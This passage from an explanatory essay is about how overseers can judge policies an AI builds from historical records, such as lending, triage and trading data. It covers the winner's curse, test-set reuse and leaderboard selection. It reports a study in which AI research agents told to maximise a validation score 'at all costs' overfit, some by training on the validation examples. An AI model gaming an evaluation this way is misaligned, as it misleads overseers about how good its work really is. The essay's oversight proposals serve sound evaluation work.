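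Lenders have long tried to correct for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by inferring them from the outcomes of accepted ones. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik found in 2004 that the assumption behind this correction holds only under narrow conditions. *The price of a weak shadow variable* concludes that the German bank's data don't contain the information the correction needs.

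The bank can at least calculate how much the gap matters. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assumes a limit Γ on how much the odds of an outcome differ between observed and hidden cases that look the same on paper. If a share p of the accepted applicants default, the share among similar rejected applicants lies between

$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

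For p = 4.2% and Γ = 2, the range is 2.2% to 8.1%. For Γ = 5, it is 0.9% to 18%. If the bank breaks even at a default rate of 6%, it can't tell from either range whether lending to these people would be profitable. Another million records of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range, and the bank has to choose Γ from outside knowledge.

Researchers often fill in the missing outcomes with a predictive model and then score the new policy on the predictions. The search then favours decisions whose results the model overestimates, which is a second kind of selection luck. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this problem can remain even with unlimited data from a randomised experiment.

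In a version of their example, a drug's benefit rises steadily up to 99% of the largest dose and then falls to zero at the largest dose. A researcher fits a straight line through the origin, and its typical error is only about 6% of the maximum benefit. But the line keeps rising, so she chooses the largest dose, where the line predicts 99.5% of the maximum benefit and patients actually get none. Using one half of the data to choose the dose and the other half to evaluate it doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line.

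Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with no assignment able to raise employment above what random assignment achieved. The usual method still gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees, which relied on similar methods, were 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that the published estimates were wrong, and one of the teams that produced them has since made new estimates that don't depend on predicted outcomes and also support a gain.

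The same study found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported improvements from policies built on historical data. All but two evaluated the policy with predicted outcomes, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to score it. The search covered only one journal and only papers that reported an improvement, so such evaluations may be less common elsewhere.

Researchers can use a sounder method if the past decisions were partly random. They keep only the cases where the old decision matches the new policy's, and give more weight to those where that decision was unlikely. If officials had sent refugees to ten cities at random, about a tenth of the records would match any new assignment, so the standard error would be roughly three times as large as if every record counted. The German bank can't use this method if its scorecard gave the rejected applicants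 no chance of a loan.

### The price of a million trials

Suppose the AI considers only policies that lend to half of the 4,000 past borrowers, whose outcomes the bank knows. If the policies pick their halves at random, their default rates average 4.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points. The best of 100 such policies would appear to have a default rate of about 3.4%, and the best of a million about 2.7%. None of these policies would reduce defaults among new borrowers.

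Going from 100 to a million independent trials raises the luck threshold from about 2.5 to 4.9 standard errors, and the standard error falls with the square root of the number of records. To bring the threshold back to its old level, the bank needs

$$\left(\frac{4.87}{2.53}\right)^2 \approx 3.7$$

times as much data. The table shows how far below the true default rate the best worthless policy would appear to be, in percentage points.

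| Past loans | Best of 100 policies | Best of a million policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 14,800 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 400,000 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A bank with a large set of comparable loans can therefore test a million policies with little risk of overfitting, provided that the policies come from a fixed list. An AI that thinks of a thousand policies but scores only one has run one trial. But an AI that reads the individual records can overfit far more than you would expect from its number of trials. It could write a single policy with enough conditions to exclude exactly the 169 people who defaulted, and that policy would have a perfect score. The bank would discover the overfitting when it tested the policy on held-out loans.

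### When the record is long enough

How long a record needs to be depends on the size of the claimed improvement. Suppose 4% of a hospital's emergency patients die, and an AI proposes a new rule for deciding who sees a doctor first. If the rule halves the death rate, a comparison between two groups of about 580 patients has an expected t-statistic of 2. If it lowers the rate to 3.9%, each group needs about 300,000 patients to reach the same t-statistic. A trader with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs 11 years of returns to reach it, so trading is closer to the second case. An AI that finds large improvements would need much less data to demonstrate them than most traders do.

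A log can also contain less evidence than its number of cases suggests. If any two loan defaults have a correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier mortgage example, the default rate varies between periods with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, however many loans the bank makes. Some of this variation affects the old and new policies equally, so it cancels out when the bank compares them. But a policy that favours people in insecure jobs will look good in a boom, and 400,000 loans from the same boom won't reveal the problem.

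### Errors that more data cannot remove

The total error in a policy's score has a part that comes from sampling and a part that doesn't. If s is the spread of individual outcomes, n the number of records and b the fixed error, the typical size of the total is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{n} + b^2}.$$

If b is 1 percentage point, the bank's typical error falls only from 1.05 points with 4,000 loans to 1.00 with 400,000. The AI's prior knowledge of the outcomes and later changes in conditions both contribute to b, so more data can't make up for them as it can for extra trials.

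An AI's training text may include public data sets used to test its strategies, but it probably doesn't include a bank's private loan records. Keeping the records private is only partial protection, because other text can still reveal what happened after the loans were made. For example, text from after 2020 describes how the pandemic stopped most air travel. If an AI trained on that text designs a lending policy using loans from 2019, the policy may turn down airline staff and score well without being any better at predicting the next shock.

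Conditions will change to some degree under any new policy, partly because of the policy itself. Applicants learn which answers lead to a loan. Nurses who know that a triage rule gives priority to chest pain may record it more often. A lender's data also change, because it sees repayments only from the people the new policy approves. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates of lenders that repeatedly retrain their models and correct for rejected applicants. The models' accuracy could rise with retraining while they missed many more of the cases they were supposed to catch.

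### Where trading is easier, and where it is harder

Trading strategies are unusually easy to evaluate. Prices are fully logged, results arrive every day, and a small trader can compute what she would have earned from a trade she didn't make. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* checks an automated trading system this way, by following the market after the system rejects a trade. A bank can't observe whether a borrower it rejected would have repaid, and it may wait three years for the result of a loan it makes. If backtests have misled investors even under trading's conditions, historical records of loans or patients deserve at least as much suspicion on these points.

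Trading is unusually hard because real edges are tiny and competitors remove them. A hospital doesn't lose the benefit of a better triage rule when other hospitals copy it. Lending is somewhere in between, since a bank that discovers reliable borrowers whom others reject will soon have to compete for them. The 73% fall in the Sharpe ratios of investment banks' strategies therefore can't be used to estimate how much results would fall in medicine. An AI working on a problem that few people have studied carefully could find improvements much larger than the noise in the historical data, in which case little of its score would come from selecting a strategy that happened to get lucky.

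### Test sets that survived heavy reuse

Machine learning provides the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the trading record. Researchers spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which should have led to severe overfitting. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images from the same sources with nearly the same procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

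All the classifiers did worse on the new images, losing 3 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test sets, later models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

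Recht and colleagues instead attribute most of the drop to slightly harder images. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set that differed only in how readily human workers had matched each image to its label, and average accuracy varied by 14 percentage points between them. They caution that test reuse could still have lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which their comparison wouldn't detect. The result gives an overseer less reason to worry about selection luck but more reason to worry about changed conditions, because a small difference in how people picked the images lowered accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

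Contests on the website Kaggle separate the two causes better. Each time contestants submit, they see their score on a public part of the test set, but a private part determines the final ranking. Kaggle usually splits the test set at random, so any systematic gap between the two scores comes from reuse of the public part, not from a change in the data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 contests and found little overfitting, even in contests with up to 35,000 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

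Roelofs and colleagues examined 34 contests scored on accuracy, and five had larger gaps between public and private scores. One of the five had a split that wasn't random. Three had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 examples, far below the 10,000 that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable minimum. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. Counts of loans or trading days can mislead in the same way, because cases that share a cause contain less information than the same number of independent cases.

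Individual contestants did overfit. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which the leader on the public data finished eighth. His team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. *The Ladder* (2015) notes that Kaggle makes overfitting harder by restricting how often contestants may submit and how precisely it reports scores. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle problems, uses the private scores because public ones are sometimes overfitted. Still, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, reports that public and private scores usually move together.

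This evidence comes from human contestants, who might search less aggressively than an AI. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let AI research agents improve models on eight data sets, for up to several hundred rounds each. The agents saw only their scores on a validation set, and the researchers found no overfitting when they checked the results on a further set they had kept hidden. The agents did equally well when they were told only whether each new model beat the best so far.

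The yes-or-no answers also guarantee a limit on how far the final model's score can be from its true value. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers that end in a seventh improvement. The final model can depend on the validation set only through that sequence, so this is like choosing among 14 million models fixed in advance. With 5,000 validation examples, the score is then within 4.7 percentage points of its true value with at least 95% confidence, however the agent searches.

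The result was very different when Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on hidden data. Some agents had trained on the validation examples. The researchers deliberately made overfitting easy in several tasks by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels, so 38 out of 102 isn't a normal rate. The result does show that access to individual records matters more than the number of attempts.

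### Hidden trials on a leaderboard

Reuse causes more trouble when developers can withdraw their bad scores. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

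To see how much luck this could add, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues report larger gains in a simulation where the versions differ in quality, but they give the gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Part of any such gain is real, because a company that picks the best of several different versions may get a better model.

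The researchers also trained a model on questions and votes from the leaderboard. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the training had limited benefits on other tasks. Most of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

The contrast with trading arises mostly because real differences between classifiers are larger relative to luck. For a classifier with 80% accuracy, the standard error on 10,000 test images is 0.4 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points, more than 99% of the variation in their scores is real, compared with 31% in the earlier example of 100 trading strategies. Many classifiers also make the same mistakes, which further reduces the effect of luck on which one scores best.

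| | Typical Kaggle contest | Trading backtest | The bank's new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Thousands of largely separate examples | A few years of returns | 4,000 loans made under shared economic conditions |
| Real differences compared with luck | Large | Small | Unknown |
| Outcome known for every possible decision | Yes | Yes, for small trades | Only for approved applicants |
| Later cases resemble the test cases | Yes, because of the random split | Only if the market stays similar | Only if applicants and the economy stay similar |

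The reassuring results therefore apply to one part of the bank's question. If the bank hides a random set of past loans from the AI, it can learn quite reliably how well a policy would have sorted those borrowers, but not how rejected applicants would have behaved or what will happen in the next recession.

### What an overseer could ask for

An overseer at the bank could first ask for a record of every policy that the AI scored on the log. This is easy if the bank keeps the data on its own computer and returns only scores, as in the experiment with the research agents. *What survives honest evaluation?* proposes the same approach outside finance but doesn't test it there. A programming agent, for example, would face a hidden set of tests, with a pass mark that depends on how many versions it had tried on the visible tests. The record is incomplete if the AI has its own copy of the data,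 and even a complete record can't supply missing outcomes.

She could also ask for a short description of the policy and have a second AI rebuild it from other data. When Bertran and colleagues used descriptions of at most 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), the rebuilt models failed to match the originals at every one of the 38 overfitted checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. A short description is weak protection against overfitting when the record is also short. The rule "Buy on the 11th business day and hold for four days" takes only a few words, yet it performed best on a series of random prices.

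Testing on data from after the AI's training ensures that it cannot remember the outcomes. For a model trained on text up to February 2026, the bank could use loans from March 2026 onwards. If the loans run for three years, the first complete results arrive in March 2029, when the bank will probably be using a different model. The bank could judge the policy earlier by missed payments in the first six months, but this test might favour applicants who pay at first and default later. The bank would also still have no repayment data on the applicants its old policy rejected.

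A prediction stated in advance makes each new result more informative. Suppose the AI predicts a 4% default rate among 1,000 applicants whom the old policy would have rejected. If the true rate is 8%, the bank should see about 80 defaults instead of 40, a difference of more than six standard errors. The prediction must specify the group, the date and the range of default rates that would count as failure. An AI that makes dozens of predictions will get some right by luck, and a recession could make a sound prediction fail. The bank can allow for a recession by comparing the new borrowers with others who took out loans in the same months.

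The most informative request is a staged trial, in which the bank obtains the missing outcomes by lending to a random sample of the applicants on whom the two policies disagree. If each loan is €5,000 and a default loses all of it, 80 defaults cost €400,000 before interest from the other borrowers, which may be small compared with the loss from adopting a bad policy for every customer. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends choosing policies that stay close to past decisions, because their effects can be estimated from logged data with less noise. However, such cautious changes will usually bring smaller improvements.

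Sometimes the missing outcomes already exist and can be looked up. A hospital may not know what happened to patients who later went elsewhere, but it can ask the other hospitals. Mansouri tested ways to choose which cases to look up, using loans whose known repayments he had hidden. When he chose the most informative cases, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about large losses, compared with 16% when he chose cases at random. This doesn't work for rejected loans, which have no repayment outcomes to look up.

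A hospital that tries a new triage policy on a few patients, like a fund that tries a strategy with a small amount of money, limits the total damage but may learn little about rare harm. If the policy causes no avoidable deaths among 1,000 patients, the hospital can rule out a rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence. In a hospital with 100,000 emergency patients a year, that still allows up to 300 avoidable deaths a year. The hospital could first record what the policy would decide while doctors follow the old rules. This is safe and can reveal obvious mistakes, but it doesn't show how patients would have fared under the new policy.

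A trial is also weaker evidence when outcomes are slow. If a cancer screening policy affects deaths only after ten years, a two-year trial can measure how many tumours doctors find but not whether anyone lives longer. Expanding the policy after two good years would expose many more people to it before anyone knows whether it reduces deaths.

A trial also can't contain harm that spreads beyond its participants. If a new rule for prescribing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria, they can infect patients in other hospitals, and withdrawing the rule doesn't remove them. The overseer needs strong evidence from outside the trial, such as laboratory work on resistance, before she allows even the first stage.
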